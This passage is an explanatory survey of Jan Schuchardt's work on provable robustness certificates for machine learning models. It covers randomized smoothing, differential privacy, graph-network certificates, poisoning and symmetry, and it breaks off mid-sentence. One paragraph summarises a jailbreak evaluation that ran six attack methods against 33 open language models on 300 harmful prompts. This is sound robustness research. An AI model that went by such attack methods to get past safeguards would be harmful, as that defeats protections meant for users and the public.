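# Jan Schuchardt's research on provable guarantees for machine learning models

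## Provable guarantees and the two tools Schuchardt uses

Jan Schuchardt is a machine learning researcher who proves limits on how much a model's behaviour can change when someone alters its data. Researchers study this because slight changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer, and an attacker who inserts examples into the training data can corrupt a model before anyone uses it. A robustness certificate is a proof that a given prediction stays the same under every change in a stated set, such as all images within some distance of the original. This set is called the threat model, and it defines what the adversary can do.

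Schuchardt completed his doctorate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich in 2026 and now works in London as a research scientist at Morgan Stanley Machine Learning Research. On his homepage, he gives his aim as provable guarantees for trustworthy machine learning, during both training and prediction. He is mostly interested in structured data (images, time series, graphs) and in methods that inject randomness. Two such methods recur in his papers. Randomized smoothing protects predictions, and differential privacy protects the people in a dataset.

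### Proofs against tests

Schuchardt makes the case for proofs in his first paper on the subject, *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021), which shares its title with his 2020 master's thesis. He and his colleagues object that researchers can test existing defences, such as training a model on attacked examples, only against attacks they already know, so a new attack may defeat them later.

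The history of the field supports the case for provable guarantees. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, recount how adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, multi-step attacks followed, defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then targeted distillation.

Cullen and colleagues tell this story as part of a critique of certificates. Their first objection is that a certificate covers only its threat model. A proof about small changes in pixel values probably does not cover a rotated image, and a company that hears the word "certified" may drop its other protections. Their more fundamental objection is that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is certified at every input but useless, and an image that an attacker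 has already altered can have a valid certificate for the wrong class.

Schuchardt's later papers partly address the first complaint by widening or correcting the threat model. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) allows for adversaries who control entire nodes of a graph. A 2023 paper with Yan Scholten and Stephan Günnemann revises what counts as a small change when the task has symmetries. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) covers an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the test input. None of these papers addresses the second complaint, so anyone who needs to know that an answer is right still needs other evidence.

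Schuchardt has also worked on testing models without proving guarantees. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) measure how easily attackers can get harmful answers out of large language models. They ran six known attack methods against 33 open models on 300 harmful prompts, with 727 attack variants per prompt, and counted an attack as successful if any variant worked. This took about half an hour per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. They then tested whether faster methods could predict the results. Submitting the harmful prompt undisguised takes about a second. It rarely works on robust models, but its success rates ranked models from different families in nearly the same order as the full set of attacks did (a rank correlation of 0.94). The best linear correlation among the faster tests was 0.87.

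The ranking needs at least 50 prompts, because with fewer, a robust model's failure rate tends to be measured as exactly zero. Beyer and colleagues also note that they tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Since they used six known attacks as the benchmark, the result has the same weakness criticized in the 2021 paper. For language models of this size, though, such an estimate is much easier to get than a proof.

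### White box, black box, gray box

Researchers who want a proof have two established routes. The first, white-box certificates, analyses a model's internals, such as its weights. Some of these certificates track the range of values that each layer can produce when the input varies. Others use a Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a two-class model outputs a score f(x), whose sign decides the class, and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, then no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can change the predicted class. White-box guarantees usually hold with certainty, but researchers have to derive them anew for each architecture.

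Provable guarantees are especially hard to get when the attacker alters the training data, because the proof must then account for the whole training process. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) found existing white-box certificates against such attacks only for decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and naive Bayes classifiers. They gave the first one for neural networks, but it applies to sufficiently wide networks and requires solving an optimization problem that grows with the number of labelled examples.

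Black-box certificates do not depend on a model's internals, only on the probabilities with which it gives each answer when its input is random. They therefore hold for every model with the same probabilities. This makes them portable but also pessimistic, because the proof has to cover even unrealistic models.

Schuchardt works on gray-box certificates, which fall between black-box and white-box ones. They use the model's output probabilities plus one known structural fact about the model. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses the fact that some models give the same answer when the input is rotated or shifted. Earlier work, which the paper cites, had already tightened black-box certificates with knowledge of a classifier's gradients.

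In many of his other papers, the structural fact comes from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, or whole graphs, by passing messages along the edges. In each round, every node updates its description using those of its neighbours. After k rounds, the prediction for a node depends only on nodes within k steps of it, which limits how far an attacker's changes can reach.

### Gaussian randomized smoothing

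Randomized smoothing is the black-box part of a gray-box certificate. The easiest version to follow is the one with Gaussian noise that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019.

Any classifier g can serve as the base classifier for a smoothed classifier f. Given an input x, such as an image, f adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs g on the noisy copy, and repeats both steps many times. It then returns the class g predicted most often.

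The next step is to estimate the probability that the neural network predicts that class under noise. Nobody can compute this probability exactly, so one draws fresh noisy copies, counts how often the class wins, and calculates a lower confidence bound p. The true probability is at least p, except with some small chance α. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 copies and sets α to 0.001.

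Now suppose an adversary shifts x by Δ, a change of length ‖Δ‖. The noisy copies of the old image and those of the new one come from two overlapping clouds, and no classifier can treat heavily overlapping clouds very differently. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, gives the exact limit. Among all classifiers that choose the winning class with probability at least p around x, the worst one still chooses it around the shifted image with probability

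Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. While this number stays above one half, the class keeps its majority. That happens exactly when ‖Δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), and σΦ⁻¹(p) is the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A shift of length 0.3 can lower the probability to 0.75 at worst, and no shift shorter than 0.64 can lower it to one half. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an adversary could change a single value by the full 0.64. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the same shift changes each value by less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

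The certificate holds with confidence 1 − α, because p comes from a sample. It covers the vote, f, rather than the original network g. A single run of g may well give a different prediction inside the radius, so certifying f and then deploying g provides no guarantee.

The radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from p alone. Gray-box certificates can improve on it by taking the worst case over a smaller set of classifiers. If g ignores rotations and the worst classifier in the set does not, the proof can exclude that classifier. The minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower, so the certificate either stays the same or improves.

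### How far certificates scale

The usual measure of progress is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Sun and colleagues report these percentages for smoothing:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
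| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| σ chosen per image, classifier fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

More noise allows guarantees at larger radii but lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues reduce this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image, although a fixed σ = 0.5 still does slightly better at every radius up to 1.5.

The first row has a zero because the number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound p is only about 0.9993, which caps the radius at roughly 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap to about 1.9.

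Researchers have recently scaled white-box certificates to much larger networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained models with one to two billion parameters in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Most earlier systems of this type had 32 million parameters or fewer. Their largest model classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly and certifies 41.2% at radius 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for radius 1 classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%. These certificates are deterministic and need no sampling. However, the design excludes standard components such as attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control, so the method cannot certify a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

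Smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy than the method of Hu and colleagues. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report 56.08% certified accuracy for a smoothed ImageNet model at radius 0.14. The two results come from different networks, so the 15-point gap is only a rough guide to the difference between the methods. The gap is wider at radius 1, but there the smoothed system uses a large pretrained classifier and a diffusion model that removes the noise first.

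Smoothing slows prediction because the model must run many times for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues needed 2,000 model runs per image. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each input and measured about 14 seconds per input for standard smoothing and about 23 seconds for their own method on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller.

Two papers from 2026 reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step to a single run (the vote itself still takes 50) by weakening the guarantee. Their test may approve some inputs whose prediction an attacker has flipped, but such cases are guaranteed to make up at most a chosen fraction of all inputs on average, 5% in their ImageNet experiment.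 The share of images that the method certifies falls from 70% to 56%. This may be a good tradeoff for a service that handles mostly harmless traffic, but it is a poor one for somebody who needs to rely on one particular prediction, because the guarantee holds only on average and not for any single input.

### Differential privacy, and where the two tools meet

Differential privacy starts from a different worry: that the output of an algorithm will reveal whether some person's record was in the data. The remedy is again to add randomness. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomized algorithm M, such as a noisy training procedure, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs

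Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

In *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) explain that the two output distributions should be almost indistinguishable. If ε = 0.5 and δ is negligible, an outcome that has a 10% chance when a person's record is in the data has a chance between about 6% and 16.5% when the record is left out. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

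Like the argument behind smoothing, the inequality bounds how far an output distribution can move when the input changes. To turn the privacy guarantee into a robustness certificate, let x be an image, let its neighbours be all images within distance r, and let M add noise. Let S be the set of noisy images that g assigns to the winning class, which has probability at least p around x. The definition, with x and x′ swapped where needed, then guarantees that the class has a probability of at least e^(−ε)(p − δ) around any neighbour. If this bound exceeds one half, the vote cannot change. With p = 0.9 and negligible δ, that is true for every ε below about 0.59.

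Fixing a single pair of ε and δ in advance usually gives a smaller radius than the Gaussian formula. Saxena and colleagues recover the tight bound by using the smallest valid δ for every ε at once.

The two guarantees still differ in scope. Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbours and every set S, and the designer ensures this in advance by choosing the noise. A robustness certificate covers one input and one winning class, and it depends on the value of p measured at that input, so the same smoothed model can have a large radius on one photograph and none on another.

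Lécuyer and colleagues used this connection before Schuchardt did, building robustness certificates from differential privacy in 2019. Cullen and colleagues judge that the direct worst-case analysis, used above for Gaussian noise, has since performed better. Schuchardt's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic Gray-Box Robustness Certification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), returns to the connection. On his homepage, he recommends it to readers who want to know how randomized smoothing relates to differential privacy and how to specialize the two to graph neural networks.

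## Robustness certificates for graph neural networks

A graph neural network often labels every node of one large graph in a single pass. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and each node has binary attributes that record which words occur in the paper. The graph neural network predicts each paper's field. An attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible can add or delete words and citations, but must choose a single altered graph, which the model uses to predict all the labels.

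Before 2021, certificates for node labels ignored the fact that an attacker must use the same altered graph against all nodes. Researchers proved for one node at a time that no permitted change could flip its label, then counted the nodes with such a proof. This count is valid but pessimistic, because it allows a different altered graph for each node. Schuchardt and colleagues published the first certificate that assumes a single altered graph. Their "collective certificate" gives a lower bound on the number of predictions that all stay unchanged under any one attack.

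### How the collective certificate works

The improvement comes from the locality of message passing. Only nearby nodes, called the receptive field, can affect a node's prediction. An attacker who wants to flip labels in distant parts of the graph therefore has to make changes in each part, and may run out of allowed changes.

The method starts from single-node certificates, called base certificates, which can come from any existing technique. Suppose the attacker may only add attributes, at most r of them in the whole graph. For each node n, let pₙ be the smallest number of additions that its base certificate does not cover, so a node with a proof against 2 additions has pₙ = 3. Let bₘ be the number of additions the attacker makes at node m, and let ψₙₘ be 1 if m lies in the receptive field of n and 0 otherwise. Finally, let tₙ be 1 if node n counts as lost and 0 if it does not. For a graph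 with N nodes, the certificate is the solution of an integer program:

minimize N − Σₙ tₙ

subject to Σₘ ψₙₘ bₘ ≥ pₙ tₙ for every node n, and Σₘ bₘ ≤ r.

The first constraint lets node n count as lost only if at least pₙ changes fall inside its receptive field. The second enforces the attacker's budget. Solving the program finds the most damaging way to spread the budget over the graph, and the minimum is the number of nodes guaranteed to keep their labels.

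Integer programs can be very slow to solve, and on the Cora citation graph a single certificate took up to 94 hours. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore relax the problem to a linear program, in which bₘ can be any non-negative number and tₙ any number between 0 and 1. This lets the attacker make half a change or partly defeat a node. The relaxed attacker has all the real attacker's options and more, so the minimum cannot rise and the guarantee stays valid. In the cases small enough to solve both ways, the relaxation lowered the certified share of nodes by at most 4.3%.

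A graph of three separate clusters with 10 nodes each illustrates all three counts. Each node's prediction depends only on its own cluster and has a base certificate against 2 changes, and the attacker can make up to 5.

Certifying each node separately certifies 0 of the 30 nodes, since all 5 changes could target any one node and its proof covers only 2. The integer program certifies 20, because 3 changes in one cluster exceed what the proofs for its 10 nodes cover, and the remaining 2 are too few to do the same to a second cluster. The linear program allows fractional values, so the attacker can use those 2 changes to set tₙ to 2/3 for each node in a second cluster. That adds 6.67 lost nodes to the first 10 and leaves 13.33. The number of safe nodes must be whole, so it is at least 14.

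The certificate does not identify the safe nodes. In the example, 20 nodes survive every attack, but the attacker chooses which cluster to sacrifice.

When an attacker can combine several kinds of change, such as adding attributes and deleting edges, a single threshold pₙ no longer describes a base certificate, so the integer program uses a list of the smallest combinations that the certificate fails to cover. If the base certificates come from the smoothing method for sparse data that Bojchevski and colleagues published in 2020, the program is tight, meaning that no stronger guarantee follows from the output probabilities and the receptive fields alone. This makes it a gray-box certificate in the sense introduced earlier, with the receptive fields as the known structure.

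### What the numbers mean

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the linear program on citation networks and on graphs built from collections of text. They trained two-layer networks on a few labelled nodes per class, certified all the nodes not used for training or validation, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the average certifiable radius, in changes to the whole graph:

| Graph | Attack | Node by node | Collective |
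|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer (2,110 nodes) | Deleting attributes | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Reuters (862 nodes) | Deleting attributes | 6.54 | 265.62 |
| WebKB (877 nodes) | Deleting attributes | 8.08 | 309.32 |
| Citeseer | Adding attributes | 17.12 | 971.36 |

The first three rows use randomized smoothing for the base certificates. The last row uses a white-box method by Zügner and Günnemann and limits the attacker to 21 additions per node. Each of the two Citeseer certificates took less than half a second to compute.

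The two figures in every row describe the same model, with the same weights, predictions and base certificates, and only the proof has improved. A single Citeseer paper is no safer than before, because an attacker who cares only about that paper can use the whole budget in its neighbourhood. The collective figure is therefore suited to assessing attacks on many labels at once, but not the risk to one particular label.

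The size of the increase also depends on the metric. The average certifiable radius is the mean of all budgets r, each weighted by the share of nodes certified at that budget. It can therefore rise considerably if even a few nodes remain certified across many large budgets. Comparing the methods at a fixed share of nodes gives a smaller but still large gain. On Cora-ML, another citation network, the attacker could delete both attributes and edges. The collective method certified half the nodes against up to 39 attribute deletions, compared with 6 for the node-by-node count.

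The method can also express limits that the base certificates lack, such as a cap on the changes at each node. For an attacker who deletes 1,000 edges from Cora-ML, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubles the certified share.

The main limitation is that the collective certificate is no better than the node-by-node count when an attacker can add edges. A two-layer network labels each node from its two-step neighbourhood, but added edges can bring any node into that neighbourhood. The receptive field in the program has to include every node that could come within reach, which here means the whole graph, so every change counts against every node. Schuchardt and colleagues argue that edge additions are harder to certify in general and matter less in practice. Later researchers continued to study edge additions, since a new fake account in a social network arrives with new edges.

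### Localized smoothing

Many models have no strict receptive field. For example, a network that labels each pixel of a photograph may use the whole image to label each one, while relying mostly on nearby pixels. The 2021 method offers no benefit for such a model because every output formally depends on every input.

In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) divide an image into a grid and smooth each cell's labels with a separate noise distribution, which is weak in and around that cell and strong far away. The model keeps the detail it needs to label the cell, while the strong noise makes those labels resistant to distant changes.

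With Gaussian noise, the certificate for one output covers every altered image for which

Σ_d (change in value d)² / σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))²,

where σ_d is the noise level at value d and q is the probability of the winning label. If σ_d is the same everywhere, this reduces to the Gaussian radius from the previous section. If it ranges from 0.15 to 1.0, the same change counts about 44 times as much where the noise is weakest as where it is strongest. An attacker who wants to flip labels in two corners of the image is again forced to divide the budget, and a linear program much like the 2021 one bounds the damage. The 2021 certificate for smoothed models is a special case, with unlimited noise outside the receptive field.

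On photographs from Pascal-VOC, individual certificates of this kind stopped at a radius of 0.45, and combining them through the linear program extended the largest certifiable radius to 1.15. The difficulty is the amount of sampling, since a 3 by 5 grid needs 15 noise distributions and so 15 times as many noisy images. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave ordinary smoothing the same total number of images, it did better over most of the range, and localized smoothing kept an advantage only for some of the most accurate models. Localized smoothing worked better on Citeseer, apparently because papers in a citation network fit the assumption of locality better than pixels do. There it was more accurate and had larger certified radii than ordinary smoothing, even with fewer samples per prediction.

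### Message-interception smoothing

The certificates described so far guarantee robustness to a limited number of individual attribute changes. An attacker who runs a fake account can rewrite all of its attributes at once, and each node in Cora-ML has 2,879 attributes, so a guarantee against a few dozen changes is of little use. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* provides guarantees against attackers who control up to ρ nodes and can set all of those nodes' attributes to any values.

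The smoothed model deletes each edge with probability p_d and masks all the attributes of each node with probability p_a, then takes a majority vote over many such random graphs. A node controlled by an attacker can influence a prediction only if its attributes are unmasked and some path to the target keeps all its edges. The proof assumes the worst case, that a single message from a controlled node is enough to flip the prediction. If such a message reaches the target with probability Δ, no class probability can change by more than Δ. The attack therefore cannot change the majority vote if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ.

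For a controlled node with a single path of length ℓ to the target, Δ = (1 − p_d)^ℓ (1 − p_a). One experiment uses p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, which gives about 0.14 for a direct neighbour and 0.10 for a node two steps away. Suppose the winning class has probability 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1. The vote then withstands three controlled neighbours, or four controlled nodes two steps away, provided the attacker does not control the target itself. Black-box smoothing cannot distinguish between near and distant nodes because it does not account for where in the graph the changes are.

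The method is also faster than the earlier smoothing certificate for graphs. On Cora-ML, it used about 2,000 random graphs and took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds of preparation, while the earlier certificate used a million samples and took up to 25 minutes. However, the method cannot certify a prediction once Δ reaches one half, even if the vote is unanimous, and this strictly limits the number of controlled nodes it can handle. The guarantee also assumes a known graph structure. An attacker who can insert edges creates new paths for messages, and the proof would have to include them.

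### Hierarchical smoothing

Masking a node discards all its information, and adding noise to every node disturbs many that the attacker does not alter. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) combine the two approaches by selecting each node of a graph, or each pixel of an image, with probability p and adding noise only to the selected ones. The classifier can also take as input which ones were selected.

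Suppose the attacker alters r pixels. If the random selection misses at least one of them, the classifier receives that pixel's altered value without noise. The proof discards these cases, which occur with probability Δ = 1 − pʳ. In all other cases, every altered pixel carries noise, and an ordinary smoothing certificate applies to those pixels alone. If q is the probability of the winning class, one applies the ordinary certificate to (q − Δ)/(1 − Δ), multiplies the resulting lower bound by 1 − Δ and checks that the product exceeds one half.

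This test is demanding. With p = 0.85 and three altered pixels, Δ is about 0.39, so the winning class needs a probability of at least 0.89 before any guarantee is possible. However, 15% of the pixels stay clean on average, which helps the classifier reach such probabilities even under strong noise.

Scholten and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images against attackers who alter up to three pixels, and on Cora-ML against attackers who delete up to 40 attributes of one node. In both cases it offered better combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy than adding noise everywhere or masking alone. The advantage was clearest against attackers who make large changes to a few nodes or pixels. Setting p = 1 recovers ordinary smoothing. Schuchardt later reused the construction in privacy proofs.

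### Certificates since 2024

The first progress was on the problem of added edges. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who inserts new nodes with arbitrary attributes and connects them to the graph. They make the problem manageable by limiting each injected node to the average number of edges per node in the original graph, rounded up (4 on Citeseer). They then combine the two ideas from Munich: random deletion of edges and nodes limits the influence of each injected node, and an optimization problem over one shared graph counts the nodes whose predictions stay the same. The optimization is harder than in 2021 because injected nodes can also connect to each other, which introduces products of unknowns, but they found a linear relaxation that takes about a minute to solve.

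They certified 100 randomly chosen nodes that the model had classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of these nodes certified on Citeseer, for one setting of the smoothing:

| Injected nodes | 20 | 50 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node by node | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collective | 97.0 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 81.2 |

The node-by-node count drops sharply because it assumes that all the injected nodes can be used against each target separately. At 20 injected nodes, though, it is slightly better than the collective certificate, which loses some precision in the relaxation. Lai and colleagues suggest computing both certificates, which requires no further sampling because they use the same smoothed model.

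Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, replace random sampling with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each edge to one of many subgraphs. They run the classifier on every subgraph and take a majority vote. In the simpler version, an altered edge affects at most one vote, but an injected node with many edges can affect many. The second version splits each edge into two one-way edges and assigns all of a node's outgoing edges to the same subgraph. An attacker who controls a node can then change at most one vote per prediction, however many edges the node has. The winning label cannot change if the number of altered votes is at most about half its lead.

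This guarantee holds with certainty and covers any mixture of changes to edges, nodes and attributes. Li and Wang report that about 70% of test nodes are correctly classified and certified against 200 changes. The guarantee applies to each node separately, unlike the collective figures above, so the attacker may aim all 200 changes at one node.

It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from the graph. A lead that survives 200 altered votes requires at least 400 subgraphs, so each contains on average at most 1/400 of the edges. On a graph the size of Cora-ML, which has about 8,000 edges, each subgraph would average at most about 20 edges, and most votes would have to rely on the node's own attributes.

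Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this concern into a test in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. A classifier that ignores edges is unaffected by changes to them, so a certificate against edge changes is useless if its certified accuracy is lower than that classifier's accuracy. They report that another 2025 certificate, by Li, Wang and two co-authors for poisoned training graphs, fails this test.

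Their own paper also concerns poisoning, where the attacker alters the training data, and also relies on voting. They divide the training labels or edges among many separately trained networks, so that altering one label, or adding or deleting one edge, can affect only one vote. This works well for images. With the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, one can train 1,000 classifiers and certify 50% accuracy against 392 altered labels. Graphs usually have far fewer labels. Dividing Cora-ML's labels among 281 networks leaves each with about 4 labelled nodes for 7 classes. Even with 80 networks, accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network trained on all the data.

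Gosch and colleagues fill in the missing labels and edges with synthetic ones. Their method spreads each network's few labels along the edges to neighbouring nodes, then adds the most confident predictions from a first round of training as further labels. It also connects pairs of nodes that probably belong to the same class. It does this separately for each network, so an altered label still affects only one vote. Accuracy recovers to around 80% when the certificate covers altered labels, 76% for altered edges and 67% for both.

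The method assumes that connected nodes tend to belong to the same class, and it works poorly on graphs where they do not. The certificate for altered labels scales to large graphs, but generating edges requires too much computation for ogbn-arxiv, a standard large citation network, so effective certificates against edge poisoning remain limited to smaller graphs.

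## Robustness when the task has symmetries

When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same, so the energy is invariant under rotation. The forces on its atoms rotate with it, so they are equivariant. If t•x is the molecule x after a rotation t, an invariant model f satisfies f(t•x) = f(x) for every x and t, and an equivariant model satisfies f(t•x) = t•f(x). The orbit of x is the set of all its rotated copies.

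The same definitions apply to other transformations, such as shifting a cloud of points or renumbering the nodes of a graph. The transformations only have to form a group, which means that applying two in a row has the same effect as applying another one in the group, and that each has an inverse. Many architectures have such symmetries by design. For example, graph neural networks usually give a node the same label no matter how the nodes are numbered.

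Schuchardt first used symmetries to extend certificates to more inputs, and a year later to revise the definition of robustness itself.

### Certifying whole orbits

A robustness certificate proves that a model gives the same answer for every input in some region. If the model is also invariant under the task's symmetries, it must give that answer for any input that a symmetry can move into the region, so the certified region grows to include the full orbit of every input in it. Schuchardt and Günnemann call this an orbit-based certificate.

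The argument works for any invariant model with any certificate. Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote, but designers build the invariance into the base classifier, so applying the argument also requires a proof that the vote is invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that if the base classifier is invariant under rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings of the points, so is the vote, provided the Gaussian noise is equally strong in every coordinate.

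Suppose an attacker moves two points on a line from 0 and 1 to 10 and 11.2. The change is (10, 10.2), which has length 14.3, far outside a certified radius of 0.5. Subtracting the average shift of 10.1 leaves (−0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.14. If shifting both points equally doesn't change the classifier's prediction, the radius of 0.5 covers this attack, because apart from the shift, the attacker has only stretched the pair slightly.

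A shift-invariant model is safe against a change Δ if Δ minus its average is shorter than the radius. The certified region is infinitely large because the attacker can move the whole cloud any distance without changing the prediction. For rotations, one uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the rotation that best aligns the altered cloud with the original, then checks whether the remaining distance is within the radius.

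### The best possible certificate

The orbit-based method extends an existing proof, but the worst-case classifier in that proof may not have the task's symmetry. With Gaussian noise, that classifier has a flat decision boundary, which a rotation generally changes. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore also derive a tight certificate that takes the worst case only over invariant classifiers.

An invariant classifier must give the same output for every pair of inputs in an orbit. Choosing one representative per orbit removes these constraints, because invariant classifiers then correspond exactly to classifiers of representatives. For shifts, one could move each cloud so that its first point lies at zero. The remaining problem is to distinguish two distributions, the representatives of noisy copies of the original input and those of noisy copies of the altered input. The Neyman–Pearson lemma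 again gives the exact worst case.

For shifts, this calculation gives the same formula as the simpler orbit-based method, so that method is already optimal. For rotations, the tight certificate is strictly stronger unless the attacker has only rotated the input. It has no closed formula, but in two dimensions one can estimate it by sampling from a four-dimensional normal distribution. The sampling does not require running the model again, and 100,000 samples took 0.59 seconds on a server processor.

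Schuchardt and Günnemann measured the improvement using an attack that enlarges a two-dimensional cloud, which involves no rotation to undo. With σ = 0.5 and a winning probability of 0.8, the orbit-based certificate covered changes up to length 0.4 and the tight one up to 0.73. The cloud in this test had norm 0.01 (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), so the noise was about 50 times as large as the data, and the advantage shrank for clouds with larger norms.

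The norms of real point clouds are much larger than the noise that classifiers can tolerate. They averaged 10.67 for handwritten digits from MNIST and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional object models. In one experiment, Schuchardt and Günnemann added random changes of length 0.1 to these clouds, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, and certified them with σ = 0.1. The ordinary certificate covered almost none of the clouds rotated by 2 degrees, while the share covered by each of the two symmetry-aware certificates barely changed with the angle.

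Rotating a digit cloud of norm 10.67 by 2 degrees moves it by about 0.37. With σ = 0.1 and the 10,000 noisy copies used here, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.32, which is too small to cover that movement and explains the failure at such a small angle.

In this experiment, Schuchardt and Günnemann used the valid lower estimate of the tight certificate's value and found no sample that the tight certificate covered but the orbit-based one missed. They conclude that the simpler, orbit-based method is a good approximation in practice.

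### When the right answer is known to change

Whether a prediction should stay constant over such a large region depends on how each change affects the correct answer, which is unknown for most tasks. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer et al., 2021), which Schuchardt co-wrote, studies two problems where this effect is known.

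The first is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause's entries are variables or their negations, and at least one entry must be true. If one satisfying assignment is known, an attacker can add and remove entries, and the formula remains satisfiable as long as every clause keeps one entry that is true under that assignment. If no assignment satisfies the formula, removing entries cannot make it satisfiable, provided that each clause keeps at least one. In both cases, the correct answer is known without solving the altered problem.

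The second problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Here the attacker adds places, and the best route does change. Geisler and colleagues derive a condition under which a new stop belongs between two particular neighbouring stops on the old route, so the new best route is known.

They used these rules to attack existing neural solvers. The attacks reduced the accuracy of NeuroSAT, a graph neural network, from 89.1% to 50.0% on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. For satisfiable formulas, altering 0.2% of the entries was enough to make it misclassify more than half of them. Further training on attacked formulas raised accuracy under attack only to 54.0%. The failures clearly come from the solver, because every altered formula is a valid problem with a definite answer, and a sufficiently powerful model could be both accurate and robust.

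### A definition for equivariant tasks

Symmetries provide the same kind of knowledge for many more tasks. There is no simple formula for the exact forces in a molecule, but when the molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, base a definition of robustness on such symmetries.

Under the usual definition, a prediction f(x) is robust if every x′ within distance ε of x has a prediction within distance δ of f(x). This definition fails for inputs with symmetries because symmetric copies of one object can be far apart under the distance measure. For example, a path through four nodes in the order 1–2–3–4 can be renumbered to read 2–4–1–3. The graph keeps its shape, but all six possible edges switch between present and absent. That is the largest change possible on four nodes, so any ε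 large enough to include the renumbered path would also include every other four-node graph.

The usual definition of robustness doesn't work for outputs that should change with the input. If a model predicts an object's path in drone footage and the drone turns, the predicted path in the image should turn too, but the definition would then count even a perfect model as fragile.

For the input side, Schuchardt and colleagues measure distance after the best alignment:

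d̂(x, x′) = min over t of d(x, t•x′).

They prove that d̂ is the largest distance that treats all symmetric copies of x′ alike and never exceeds the original distance d. For graphs, if d counts altered edges and t renumbers the nodes, d̂ is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edge additions and deletions that turn one graph into a renumbered copy of the other. The two paths above have edit distance zero.

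Aligning the outputs in the same way would be too lenient, because a model whose forces all pointed in some arbitrary wrong direction would pass. Instead, one undoes the exact transformation that the attacker applied to the input. A prediction f(x) is robust under the new definition if

d_out(f(x), t⁻¹•f(t•x′)) ≤ δ for every transformation t and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The attacker makes a small change and then applies any symmetry of the task. The defender reverses that symmetry in the output and compares the result with the original prediction. If the task has no symmetries, this is the usual definition of robustness. If ε is zero, the definition measures only how far the model departs from equivariance at x.

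Checking this directly looks hopeless, since even deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is below a threshold is NP-hard. But for an equivariant model,

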